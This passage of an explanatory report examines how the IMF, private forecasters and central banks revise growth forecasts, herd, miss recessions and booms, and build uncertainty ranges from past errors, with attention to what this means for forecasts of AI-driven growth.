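Each revision is half the one before, so λ = 0.5. The remaining error always equals the latest revision, so β = 1. In real data, news that arrives between forecast rounds can easily hide this pattern.

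A positive slope doesn't necessarily mean that anyone reasoned badly, because many of these tests use the average of a survey. If half the forecasters update each quarter, the average moves only halfway, even if those who update adjust fully. The same happens if everyone updates but each sees a different, noisy signal and sensibly adjusts only partway. In both cases the average moves predictably even though no individual forecaster does.

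Dovern and colleagues used nearly 190,000 individual growth forecasts for 36 countries to check how much of the apparent slowness comes from averaging. At the shortest horizon, Nordhaus's slope was about 0.4 for the survey averages and 0.2 for individual forecasters. Averaging therefore accounts for about half of the slowness, and slow revision by individuals seems to account for the rest. Inattention alone doesn't explain the individuals' slowness, because 80 to 90% of them revised at least once in any three months. A Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper by Fuhrer also found that individual forecasters underreact to news.

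The IMF seems to do better than the private average, in that its later revisions are less predictable from its earlier ones. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared the revision between October and April with the revision over the following six months, using forecasts for 63 countries in 1992–2014. The slope relating the two revisions was 0.21 for the IMF and 0.35 for Consensus Economics, a firm that averages private forecasts. For advanced economies, the IMF's slope was only 0.09.

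A slope of 0.21 implies that if the IMF raises a forecast by 0.2 points in April, it will on average raise it by another 0.04 points by October. The IMF publishes its headline figures to one decimal place, so a reader would not usually see a change that small. The earlier revision also explained only about 8% of the variation in the later one.

These results cover the last year before the outcome. Aktuğ and Rezghi found that IMF forecasters overreact to news, most strongly at longer horizons, so the IMF may be slightly slow to revise its forecasts for the current year and too quick to revise those for distant years. Evidence of slow revisions therefore gives little reason to think that a five-year forecast of AI-driven growth is too low.

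### Errors that repeat

An efficient forecaster's error in one year also shouldn't help predict the error in the next. By autumn 2016, for example, IMF staff knew roughly how far they had missed growth in 2015 and could have adjusted their 2016 forecast. Celasun and colleagues tested this on the IMF's autumn forecasts for the current and next year. Outside the advanced economies, errors were significantly correlated from one year to the next in 15 to 30% of countries, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For current-year forecasts of advanced economies, the share was about 8%. They concluded that forecasters could do better in the affected countries by responding more strongly to their latest errors.

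After the financial crisis the pattern reversed. When Celasun and colleagues pooled all countries, they found that around 2005 forecast errors tended to be followed by errors in the same direction, but that overpredictions during the slump were followed by underpredictions during the recovery. They suggested that forecasters may compensate for large misses by becoming too pessimistic. The IMF also underpredicted world growth. According to Brookings' *The world economy in 2020*, it forecast in April 2009 that the world economy would shrink by 1.3% that year and grow by 1.9% in 2010, but the economy shrank by 0.7% and then grew by 5.1%.

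### Recessions and booms

Forecasts are least accurate when growth departs sharply from normal. An and colleagues defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's GDP fell, which happened 153 times in their sample, or in about 12% of cases. They counted a recession as missed if forecasters had predicted positive growth.

| Date of forecast | Missed by the IMF | Missed by private consensus | IMF's average error (points) |
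|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 147 | 148 | −5.85 |
| October of the year before | 136 | 139 | −5.15 |
| April of the recession year | 72 | 69 | −1.94 |
| October of the recession year | 40 | 35 | −0.52 |

Frequent false alarms don't explain why the IMF forecast so few recessions. In April of the year before, it forecast a recession in only 20 cases, and six of those recessions happened. The economist Andrew Brigden found a similar record in a larger set of countries. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that, by his count, the IMF had foreseen four of the 469 downturns since 1988 by the spring of the year before the downturn, and 111 by the spring of the same year.

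Some of this failure is unavoidable. A recession in the following year is rarely more likely than not, so even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would publish positive growth almost every time. An and colleagues also picked out the recession years after the fact, which guarantees that the forecasts for those years will look too high.

The forecasts published during the recession year itself are harder to excuse. The IMF was still forecasting growth in almost half of the cases in April and in about a quarter in October. Some of the misses may have been close calls, and data in some countries arrive late, but the average forecast came into line with the actual outcome only as the year was ending. An and colleagues found that forecasters usually did cut their numbers in the months before, but by far too little.

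An and Loungani showed in a VoxEU column that forecasters also almost always predict that a recession will be followed by a recovery the next year. They are right about 70% of the time. When a recession lasted a second year, almost nobody had foreseen it the previous April, and in October of the second year forecasters still expected growth in about 20% of cases.

An and colleagues found that forecasters were also slow to recognize booms, which matter more for AI. They defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation (a measure of how much growth normally varies) above the country's average. Forecasts for these years started near the average and began to rise around the middle of the year before. In December of the boom year, they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Choosing years for their high growth biases this comparison too, but that alone should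 not produce such a large error so late in the year. Later upward revisions to the GDP data may explain part of the gap.

Nordhaus thought forecasters revise slowly partly for psychological reasons, because "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". Another possible reason is that a forecaster who wrongly predicts a recession loses more reputation than one who misses a real one along with everyone else, though that would not obviously explain why forecasters miss booms. An and colleagues leaned towards a lack of information as the explanation, including economic models that cannot produce large swings away from normal growth. They also found that the results barely changed when they left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, so unpredictable financial panics don't fully explain the failure.

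On this evidence, if AI caused a sudden jump in growth, official forecasters would probably notice late and raise their forecasts in steps. But they would do much the same in an ordinary boom, so a series of upgrades can't show that AI caused the faster growth.

### How the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 moved

The IMF has published eight sets of world growth forecasts since the start of 2025, and during that time AI became part of its explanation for them.

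| Edition | Growth in 2025 (%) | Growth in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| April 2025 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| July 2025 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| October 2025 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| January 2026 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| July 2026 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| October 2026 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

From January 2026 onwards, the 2025 figures are estimates of a year that had already ended.

In April 2025 the IMF (2025) cut its forecasts after the United States announced tariffs on almost all its imports. It said the tariffs were a major shock in themselves and their unpredictability was also hurting growth. Its "reference forecast" took account of the tariffs announced by 4 April.

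By July the United States had paused many of the higher tariffs. The IMF's chief economist, Gourinchas (2025), said in the *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2025* that the average US tariff rate had fallen from 24% to about 17%. The report (IMF, 2025) also attributed the upgrade to firms rushing to import goods before tariffs rose, easier financial conditions and government spending in some large economies.

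In October the IMF (2025) concluded that the tariff damage was at the modest end of the range it had published in April. Firms had rerouted their supply chains, and most countries had not retaliated. The IMF also described a boom in AI-related investment that was supporting the US economy, and compared it with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

AI featured more heavily in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published in January. IMF staff estimated that technology spending had added about 0.3 points to annualised US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, and said such investment was helping to offset the drag from trade policy. But they attributed the higher forecast for China to government stimulus and lower US tariffs, and the higher 2025 figure for India to stronger data. The 0.2-point upgrade for 2026 should therefore not be attributed entirely to AI.

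Gourinchas said in remarks released with the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026) that the IMF had been about to raise its projections before war began in the Middle East. Instead, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) cut the 2026 forecast to 3.1%, on the assumption that the conflict would stay limited. The estimate for 2025 still kept rising, to 3.4% according to Commersant's *IMF downgrades global growth outlook as Iran war hits prices*.

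The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) described the war as a drag on energy importers and AI-driven demand as a boost to countries that supply technology. *IMF lowers global growth estimate for this year* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's BOFIT, reported that the IMF had cut its 2026 growth forecast by 0.1 percentage points but raised its 2027 forecast by 0.2, to 3.4%. In October the IMF raised the 2026 forecast back to 3.1%. IMF economists said the AI boom was offsetting some of the damage from higher oil and gas prices, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

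### Slow learning or luck

From April 2025 to July 2026, the IMF raised its growth figure for 2025 five times in a row. If forecasters were underestimating AI, the record would look like this, with each revision correcting only part of the error and another upgrade likely to follow.

A run like this can also happen by chance. If each change were equally likely to go up or down, five upgrades in a row would happen about 3% of the time. But that calculation starts at the lowest forecast in the series, which nobody could have identified in advance. Including the April 2025 cut makes it five upgrades in six changes, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 11% of the time. Two of the five upgrades came after January 2026, when the year was over and the IMF was only refining its estimate.

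The Coibion-Gorodnichenko test gives an even less stable result. With 3.5% as the outturn for 2025, regressing the errors on the revisions in the four editions from April 2025 to January 2026 gives a slope of −0.5, which suggests that the IMF overreacted. Without April, the slope is +2, which suggests that the IMF revised its forecasts much too slowly. The January 2025 forecast, made before the tariffs, was closer to the outturn than any of the next three.

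Tariffs make forecast revisions harder to interpret, because the IMF bases its forecasts on current policy. When the United States paused some of its tariffs, the IMF would have had reason to raise its forecast even if it had judged the effect of the original tariffs perfectly. An upgrade made for that reason is not evidence of how well the IMF understood AI.

The eight editions provide too few revisions to distinguish a Nordhaus slope of 0.21 from zero. If successive revisions are about the same size, the slope's standard error (its margin of uncertainty) is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of independent pairs of revisions. The editions give six pairs for each target year, so the standard error is about 0.4. Detecting a slope of 0.21 would take about 90 pairs, or more than twenty years of quarterly forecasts. An and colleagues could detect a slope of that size because they had 1,306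 combinations of country and year. Pooling countries would help less with AI, because the same news about chips and data centres affects many of them at once.

The reasons for each upgrade might be more informative than the numbers. If the IMF kept raising its forecast because of evidence it had already published, that would suggest it learns slowly. In October 2025 it already knew about the AI investment boom. But when it raised its 2026 US growth forecast in January, it cited stronger-than-expected third-quarter growth, which was new information.

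A forecaster could also be right to keep guessing low. As with ordinary recessions, a forecast that allows for the risk of a crash in the AI sector will be too low in every year without one. An observer who has seen only good years will think the forecaster is slow to learn about AI. Someone who raises the forecasts to match those years will be more accurate until the crash comes, and will then miss by more than the original forecaster.

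## Whether forecasters copy one another

The IMF and the private forecasters surveyed by Consensus Economics missed almost exactly the same number of recessions. They may have copied each other or reached the same wrong forecasts independently.

Forecasters of one economy study the same official statistics and often use similar models, so their forecasts would be similar even if they never saw each other's. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, receive the same staff forecasts of growth and inflation before each meeting, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). Similar forecasts from the members are therefore not evidence that they copied one another.

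Herding means moving a forecast towards other people's published numbers and away from one's own evidence. Some forecasters may do it for safety, because a mistake that everyone made does little harm to anyone's reputation. Others may do it because they think their rivals know more or because they haven't had time to prepare a new forecast.

Forecasters can also gain by differing from one another. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, describe a model in which some customers buy forecasts only occasionally and choose whoever did best last time. If twenty forecasters predict 2% and growth is 2%, they share those customers. A lone forecaster who predicts 4% will usually be wrong, but wins all of them if growth reaches 4%. This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate by publishing a number further from the others than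 the evidence supports.

### Drifting towards the average

Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, looked for copying in the Consensus Economics polls of growth in the United States, Britain and Japan in 1993–96. Each forecaster in these polls predicts a given year's growth 24 times, once a month, and can see what the others said the month before. For each forecaster they fitted

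this month's forecast = a + w₁ × own last forecast + w₂ × last month's average + w₃ × last month's spread + residual

A forecaster who ignored the others would give no weight to the group's average forecast (w₂ = 0). Among 31 forecasters of British growth, w₂ was clearly positive for 19. One of the 31 gave a weight of 0.41 to its own previous forecast and 0.57 to the group's average. The group's influence was much weaker in the United States, where the weights were 0.85 and 0.04, but the gap between any two forecasters there still tended to shrink by about 15% a month.

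Forecasters can converge on the wrong number. In December 1995, forecasts of US growth for that year ran from 2.6% to 3.4%, with an average of 3.24%, and all of them were above the first official figure of 2.1%. Part of the error probably arose because the US statistical agency adopted a new way of adjusting GDP for inflation in January 1996, which lowered measured growth. But Gallo and colleagues also argued that, in a large group, a few people will probably notice a real change in the economy early, and if they then move towards everyone else, the average forecast will no longer reflect what they noticed.

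Forecasts can also drift towards the average without copying. Suppose a forecaster misreads a business survey and publishes 3.0% when everyone else says 2.5%. Next month the forecaster notices the mistake and publishes 2.6%, which is closer to the average even though the forecaster never looked at it. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, showed that common tests for herding wrongly detect it when forecasters differ because of this kind of noise. The tests can also go wrong when people update at different times, because the average then contains news that the late updaters haven't yet used. When Clements applied such tests to a quarterly survey of US forecasters for 1981–2013, the results did not support herding.

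Work on exchange rates shows most clearly how much the choice of test matters. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts of nine currencies up to 2024. Tests based on forecast revisions pointed to herding in 86% of cases when they compared each forecaster with the current average forecast, but in only 44% when they used the previous month's average. Tests based on forecast errors mostly found either no herding or exaggeration.

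### A test that uses the outturn

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test of whether stock analysts copy one another when they predict company earnings, and economists have since applied it to growth forecasts. The test assumes that an honest best estimate should be too high about as often as it is too low, whatever other forecasters have said.

Suppose the latest consensus for growth is 2.0% and a forecaster's own evidence points to 2.6%. In ten years that look just like this one, growth turns out to be 1.6, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.6%. The forecaster could publish any of three numbers:

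| Behaviour | Published forecast | Years in which the forecast was too high |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.6 | 5 of 10 |
| Herding | 2.3 | 3 of 10 |
| Exaggerating | 2.9 | 7 of 10 |

If a herding forecaster's honest estimate is above the consensus, the published forecast will be lower than that estimate, so growth will exceed the forecast more than half the time. The test statistic, S, is the average of two shares, the share of forecasts above the consensus that were too high and the share of forecasts below it that were too low. Honest forecasts give S = 0.5, herding gives less, and exaggerating differences from the consensus gives more.

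Averaging the two shares keeps shocks that affect all forecasters from distorting the test. If growth in all ten years had been half a point lower, the honest forecast of 2.6% would have been too high in eight of them, and an honest forecast of 1.4%, the same distance below the consensus, would have been too low in two. The shares would be 0.8 and 0.2, so S would still be 0.5. For the same reason, a general lean towards optimism does not by itself look like herding.

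The test does not reveal motives, though. It cannot distinguish slow revision that stops at 2.3% from herding. A forecaster who relies too heavily on a noisy private estimate will end up in the exaggerating row without meaning to stand out.

### What the test finds

Rülke and colleagues ran the test on 226,851 Consensus Economics growth forecasts by 1,604 forecasters in 45 countries, up to 2011. In forecasts for the current year, they found exaggeration in 20 countries and herding in nine. In forecasts for the next year, they found exaggeration in 31 and herding in five. The herding countries were mostly emerging economies, including Argentina, Mexico, Turkey and the Baltic states.

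Income did not explain the pattern well, but crises did. S averaged about 0.57 in quiet times and fell by about 0.07 for each step on a six-point scale that counted the kinds of crisis a country was in, such as a banking crisis, a currency crash or a default. Two kinds of crisis at once would lower it to about 0.43. Rülke and colleagues concluded that forecasters stay close to one another's forecasts when the future is uncertain. That is plausible, but crises also produce a lot of news quickly, and S would also fall if forecasters were slow to revise their forecasts in response.

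*Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* (Clements, 2015) also found that US forecasters of annual growth and inflation tended to exaggerate their differences, except at the shortest horizon, where they herded.

Frenkel, Rülke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Do private sector forecasters chase after IMF or OECD forecasts?*, found that private forecasters in the G7 tended to set their forecasts away from those of the IMF and OECD, and that the effect lasted about three months. The paper tested this by putting the IMF's or OECD's latest forecast in place of the consensus. Zimmermann's (2012) doctoral thesis reports the figures in a fuller version of the study. For current-year growth, S was 0.58 against the IMF and 0.55 against the OECD. The main exception was German growth for the next year, where S was 0.44 against the IMF.

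Members of central bank committees have other motives, since they can use a forecast to argue about interest rates. Rülke and Tillmann (2010), in *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, used the individual forecasts that FOMC members submitted in 1992–98, except the chairman's, which the dataset lacks. For growth, S was 0.53, with a margin of error that included 0.5. For inflation it was 0.61 to 0.65, and the exaggeration came mainly from members without a vote that year. Nakazono (2013), in *Strategic behavior of Federal Open Market Committee board members*, found that governors, who always vote, stayed close to the committee's previous consensus, while the regional bank presidents, most of whom take turns voting, moved away from it. Nakazono thought the governors wanted to show Congress forecasts that fitted their policy, and the presidents wanted to influence the debate.

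The evidence that forecasters copy each other's growth numbers is therefore weaker than the clustering of their forecasts suggests, at least for rich countries in normal times. But most of the evidence on copying comes from private forecasters, who sell their work or want publicity. A budget office has little to gain from being the only one to predict a boom, and a lot to lose if it is wrong, so the private results may not apply to official forecasts.

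### The IMF against the private consensus

If the IMF had much better or much worse information than private forecasters, the accuracy of its forecasts should differ from theirs. Celasun and colleagues compared the IMF's spring and autumn forecasts for 2004–17 with the Consensus Economics averages from March and September, a few weeks earlier. For three of the four forecasts, the IMF's typical error was smaller in 56 to 66% of countries. For the fourth, the spring forecast of the next year's growth, it was smaller in only about 40%. Few of the differences were statistically significant, about as many as would be expected by chance.

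Repeating the comparison with the April and October averages gave private forecasters a little more time, and their forecasts now beat the IMF's in most countries. A few extra weeks of data seem to have mattered more than who made the forecast.

Forecasters would have similar accuracy whether they used the same data or copied one another. In either case, matching predictions of an AI boost from the IMF and the private consensus should not count as two independent confirmations.

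### The narrow band around 2%

Institutional forecasts of US growth are now very close together. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect growth of about 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The median answer in their survey of experts and the public was 2.5%. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* puts the institutional range at 1.9% to 2.1%. The survey median was higher than only eight of the nine institutional forecasts in the comparison, so Morningstar's range must leave one out.

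Eight institutions could all forecast growth near 2%, within 0.2 points of one another, without copying, because they use the same productivity statistics and similar population projections, and workforce growth is fairly predictable. Such close agreement would be suspicious if they had worked from different evidence. Rounding to one decimal place makes the forecasts look even closer.

For the same reasons, the band is a poor guide to how wrong they could be. Split each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is the forecaster's own:

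error = shared error + own error

The spread between forecasters reflects only each forecaster's own error, not the error they share. Suppose the shared error is typically 1 point and the own error 0.1. The forecasts will look precise, but each will typically miss by about 1 point, and averaging nine of them will reduce that by less than 1%. Gallo and colleagues write that the variability between forecasts cannot serve as a measure of their uncertainty. When the IMF forecasts a single year's growth in advanced economies more than a year ahead, it typically misses by about 1.8 points, nine times the width of the band. Forecasts of average growth over several years should miss by less, because some of the yearly errors cancel out.

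Forecasters would mostly share any misjudgement about AI. If AI raises productivity by much more than past data suggest, every institution that extrapolates from those data will forecast too little growth.

Publishing a single central number also hides disagreement. Suppose two institutions both expect growth of 2.0% in an ordinary future and 3.5% if AI advances very fast, but one gives the fast future a 10% chance and the other gives it 30%. Their average expectations are 2.15% and 2.45%, but if each publishes the most likely outcome, both will publish 2.0%. There is some sign of this in the survey. Economists' overall growth forecasts were tightly clustered, but their forecasts varied more when Karger and colleagues asked them to suppose rapid AI progress.

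### What would show copying

The Bernhardt test could in principle settle whether these institutions herd, but it would need more than eleven years of forecasts. The standard error of S is roughly 0.5/√n for n forecasts, so reliably telling 0.43 from 0.5 takes about 200 forecasts, and nine institutions publishing twice a year produce only 18 a year. Researchers would then have to wait for the actual growth figures. The test also discards any forecast equal to the consensus, which would happen often in a band this narrow.

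Documents could be better evidence of herding than scores, because herding is a gap between what forecasters believe and what they publish. The best evidence would be internal drafts that moved towards other institutions' numbers before release, with no new data to explain the change. The components of a forecast could also provide evidence. If a budget office raised its estimate of AI's contribution by 0.3 points and, in the same edition, cut an unrelated component by 0.3 without giving a reason, it may have been trying to keep its total at 2%. One such case could be a coincidence, but shared data would not easily explain several institutions doing it in the same year.

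## How central banks turn past errors into ranges

Close agreement between forecasters is a poor guide to how wrong they could be, so several central banks publish a range based on the size of past forecast errors. The Federal Reserve could base its range on its own staff's errors alone or on those of many forecasters, depending partly on whether its staff's forecasts are more accurate than other forecasters'.

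Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared the forecasts that Fed staff prepare for policymakers, which stay confidential for about five years, with commercial ones. Tests of this kind fit

outturn = a + b₁ × Fed forecast + b₂ × private forecast + residual

If the staff know everything that private forecasters know and more, b₁, the coefficient on the staff forecast, will be close to one, and b₂, the coefficient on the private forecast, will be close to zero. Romer and Romer found roughly this in data for 1970–91. If the staff predicted 3% inflation and private forecasters predicted 4%, someone who saw both forecasts should have expected about 3%.

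The advantage didn't last. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008) found that in 1992–2001 the Fed's staff were more accurate than private forecasters only about inflation, and only at very short horizons. Both groups also did much worse than before relative to naive forecasts. The economy was unusually steady in those years, which probably made a simple average harder to beat. Ten years is a short sample, but it gives no reason to think Fed staff still know something about growth that others don't.

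### From past misses to a published range

*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes how the Fed measures the uncertainty of its forecasts. Reifschneider and Tulip found that different forecasters were about equally accurate, which supports pooling their records.

The Fed starts with forecasts that government and private forecasters published at the same time of year, so that their horizons match. For each horizon, it calculates each forecaster's root mean squared error (the typical size of a miss) over the past twenty years and averages these errors. It adds this average to the median of its policymakers' projections to get the top of the range, and subtracts it to get the bottom.

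These are the growth figures that the Federal Reserve (2026) published from its June meeting, with the ranges they imply:

| Year | Median projection (%) | Typical past miss (points) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.2 | ±1.7 | 0.5 to 3.9 |
| 2027 | 2.3 | ±1.8 | 0.5 to 4.1 |
| 2028 | 2.2 | ±2.2 | 0.0 to 4.4 |

The Fed measures growth from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next, while the IMF compares whole years, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. By September the medians had moved only to 2.3%, 2.4% and 2.2%, according to the Securities Times' *美联储FOMC经济预期*.

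If errors average zero and follow a bell curve, about 68% of them will be smaller than one RMSE, which the Fed rounds to "about 70 percent". So even if the method works perfectly, growth should land outside the range in about three years out of ten. The range for 2028 includes both a stagnant economy and one growing at more than twice the 2% that policymakers expect in the long run. Their individual projections for that year ran only from 1.8% to 2.6%.

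The Fed could change the form of its published range. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that the Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, had submitted no interest-rate projection in June and had begun a review of how the Fed communicates.

### What policymakers add by judgement

Past errors can't tell anyone whether the present is unusual. The Fed therefore asks each policymaker two more questions: whether uncertainty is higher or lower than over the past twenty years, and whether the risks to growth lean up or down. It summarises the second set of answers as

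(number who see upside risks − number who see downside risks) / total

In June 2025, 13 policymakers saw downside risks to growth, four saw balanced risks and two saw upside risks, so the index was (2 − 13) / 19 = −0.58.

The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) lists this index for 71 rounds of projections since October 2007. It was positive in only 12 and never higher than 0.2. The index for uncertainty about growth has never been negative, which means that policymakers, on balance, have never thought growth was easier to forecast than usual, although it must have been in some years.

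Their judgement has sometimes been valuable. In October 2007, two months before a severe recession began, the index of growth risks stood at −0.76. But it was −0.89 in December 2022, when the median projection for growth in 2023 was 0.5%. The economy then grew 3.2%. That miss of 2.7 points would be outside even today's one-year-ahead range of ±1.8, and almost nobody had flagged the risk of stronger growth.

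### The Bank of England's fans

Since the 1990s the Bank of England has shown the uncertainty in its forecasts as a fan chart, in which bands of colour spread out from the latest data into the future. According to the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, if today's circumstances occurred 100 times, growth should end up in the darkest central band 30 times and somewhere in the fan 90 times. The other 10 outcomes could be anywhere outside it.

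Like the Fed, the Bank started from the size of its past errors. The committee then widened or narrowed the fan by judgement. It could also tilt the fan by joining halves of two different bell curves at the most likely outcome, so that the fan stretched further in one direction than the other.

A fan is well calibrated if outcomes fall inside each band as often as the forecaster said they would. This is hard to check with a short record. Over ten independent years, a well-calibrated 90% band would miss one outcome on average, but a band that really contained only 80% of outcomes would still miss one or none about 38% of the time. Quarterly forecasts add less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because most of them overlap. For several quarters in a row during Britain's 2008–09 recession, growth was far outside the fans that the Bank had published a year earlier.

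The Bank's failure to forecast inflation accurately led to an outside review. In February 2022 the Bank expected inflation to peak at a little over 7%. According to the Economics Observatory, it reached 11.1%, and some other European countries had higher peaks and larger forecast errors.

### What Bernanke recommended

In July 2023, the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, to review the Bank's forecasting (Bank of England, 2024). His review, published in April 2024, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and outside forecasters. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a paper on the review, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors.

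Bernanke was more critical of the forecasting systems. In *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process*, he recommended modernising the Bank's software, giving staff more time to maintain models, and replacing or thoroughly revamping COMPASS, the Bank's main model of the economy. He also wanted staff to identify and explain their forecast errors.

His best-known proposal was to drop the fan chart. He thought it had weak foundations, got little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly. Aikman and Barwell (2026), who collected reactions from people who follow the Bank closely, list two related proposals, to use more scenarios and to put less weight on the central forecast that assumes interest rates will follow the path markets expect.

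Replacing fan charts with scenarios makes forecasts harder to check, because scenarios, unlike fan charts, usually come without probabilities that researchers can test against years of outcomes. Bernanke was probably right that few members of the public read the fan as a set of odds, but anyone deciding how far to trust a growth forecast still needs those odds, or at least the past errors behind them.

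The Bank of England has since started publishing more about its errors. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published in January, assesses its forecasts of inflation, GDP growth, wages and other variables, and *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical method. The February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has a central projection followed by a separate section on risks and sensitivities, and a box on lessons from the evaluation. The April edition set out scenarios, which Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) discusses alongside the Bank's warnings about the war in Iran.

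David Stockton, a former Fed official who reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2012, had already called its growth and inflation forecasts "too optimistic". He also said that its errors tended to persist and criticised the Bank for not working on them systematically, according to Professional Adviser's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability*.

### One bad year can set the width

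Any range of this kind assumes that future errors will look like those in the sample, and that assumption can be wrong. The Fed's first benchmarks were published in November 2007 (Reifschneider and Tulip, *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook from Historical Forecasting Errors*), so their sample did not include the errors of the financial crisis. Reifschneider and Tulip reported in 2017 that estimated uncertainty about real activity was considerably greater than before the crisis, while estimated uncertainty about inflation had changed little.

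Ordinary years barely affect the ranges. The June 2025 ranges used errors from 2005–24 and the June 2026 ranges used errors from 2006–25, but the growth ranges are the same to one decimal place.

In June 2020, during the pandemic, the median Fed policymaker projected that GDP would fall 6.5% that year. By September the projected fall was 3.7%, as the Federal Reserve's *Table data for charts presented with Summary of Economic Projections* (2020) shows. Data available in June 2025 show that GDP actually fell 1.0%, so the June 2020 projection missed by 5.5 percentage points.

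Leaving out 2020 alone would probably shrink the current-year range from ±1.7 to between ±1.2 and ±1.5. The RMSE is 1.7 over twenty years, so the squared errors sum to 20 × 1.7² = 57.8. The 2020 miss of 5.5 points contributes 5.5² = 30.25, more than half of the total. Without it, the RMSE over the other nineteen years is √(27.55 / 19), or about 1.2. If the 2020 miss is measured against the first official estimate, a fall of 2.5%, it is 4.0 points, and the RMSE without it is about 1.5. These figures are rough, and the exact answer would differ somewhat, because the Fed averages the records of several forecasters instead of using its policymakers' median.

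If the Fed keeps using a twenty-year window of past errors, the errors for 2008 will drop out of the June 2029 edition and those for 2020 in 2041. The ranges will then probably narrow even if forecasting has not improved.

The European Central Bank (ECB) also bases its ranges on past errors, but adjusts for outliers first. Part of the difference between its ranges and the Federal Reserve's comes from how each bank treats its worst years, so narrower ranges for the euro area don't necessarily mean that its growth is easier to forecast than that of the United States. In 2019, ECB economists found the bank's growth projections satisfactory up to a year ahead but saw a lot of room for improvement at longer horizons.

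Ranges built from past errors misstate the odds whether crisis years are included or removed. Suppose that errors in eighteen ordinary years have an RMSE of 1 point and that two crisis years each bring a miss of 5 points. The RMSE for all twenty years is √((18 + 50) / 20), or about 1.8. If errors in ordinary years follow a bell curve, about 93% of them will be inside ±1.8, while both crisis misses will be far outside, so the range is too wide for a normal year and far too narrow for a crisis. Removing the crises gives sensible odds for normal years, but those odds apply only if there is no crisis.

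The method is also no help during a crisis. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, Fed policymakers submitted no projections.

### Why a symmetric range suits a recession better than a technology shock

The Fed assumes that its ranges are symmetric, although it notes that the risks may not be. Squaring the errors discards their direction, so a large overprediction widens the range equally in both directions. If growth matches a forecast of 2.2% in nine years out of ten and is −3.8% in the tenth, a miss of 6 points, the RMSE is √(36 / 10), or about 1.9. The range then runs from 0.3% to 4.1%. The slump alone accounts for the upper half of that range, even though growth never exceeded the forecast.

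The top of the Fed's range for 2028, 4.4%, is based on the size of past forecast errors. It doesn't mean that forecasters consider 4.4% growth plausible, or that anyone has thought about what could cause it. Growth was higher than forecast in some past years, including 2020. But the 2020 error arose because policymakers had expected an even deeper slump, so it provides little evidence of how often a new technology makes an economy grow faster than forecasters expect.

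Symmetry does less harm for ordinary business cycles, because recessions and recoveries push errors in both directions and some of them cancel over a few years. If the Fed's errors for 2026, 2027 and 2028 were independent, the typical miss for average growth over the three years would be √(1.7² + 1.8² + 2.2²) / 3, or about 1.1 points. If all three errors always went the same way in proportion to their usual size, it would be (1.7 + 1.8 + 2.2) / 3 = 1.9 points. The published ranges cover each year separately, so a reader can't tell from them which of these numbers to use. A technology that raised productivity year after year would be closer to the second case, because forecasters who missed it would keep erring in the same direction.

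A fan chart that can tilt, like the Bank of England's, handles this better in principle. If the most likely growth rate were 2.0%, with a spread of 1 point below it and 2 points above, growth would beat the central forecast two times out of three and average about 2.8%. The tilt would show readers the chance of an AI boom, which the central figure alone would not. OECD economists have worked on lopsided fans for the G7, but these are designed to show the risk of a downturn.

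Choosing how much to tilt the fan is difficult. Forecasters can estimate its lower half from many past recessions, but they have no past AI booms to draw on, so they would have to set the upper half by judgement.

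## How forecasters handled earlier changes in productivity growth

Forecasters have lived through several changes in trend productivity growth, which is growth in output per hour with the effects of the business cycle removed. In the United States, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to the early 1970s, then by about 1.5% until the mid-1990s. Growth rose to nearly 3% as firms invested in information technology, then fell back to about 1.5% after about 2005. Each of these changes was more than twice as large as the top of the OECD's range for AI's effect.

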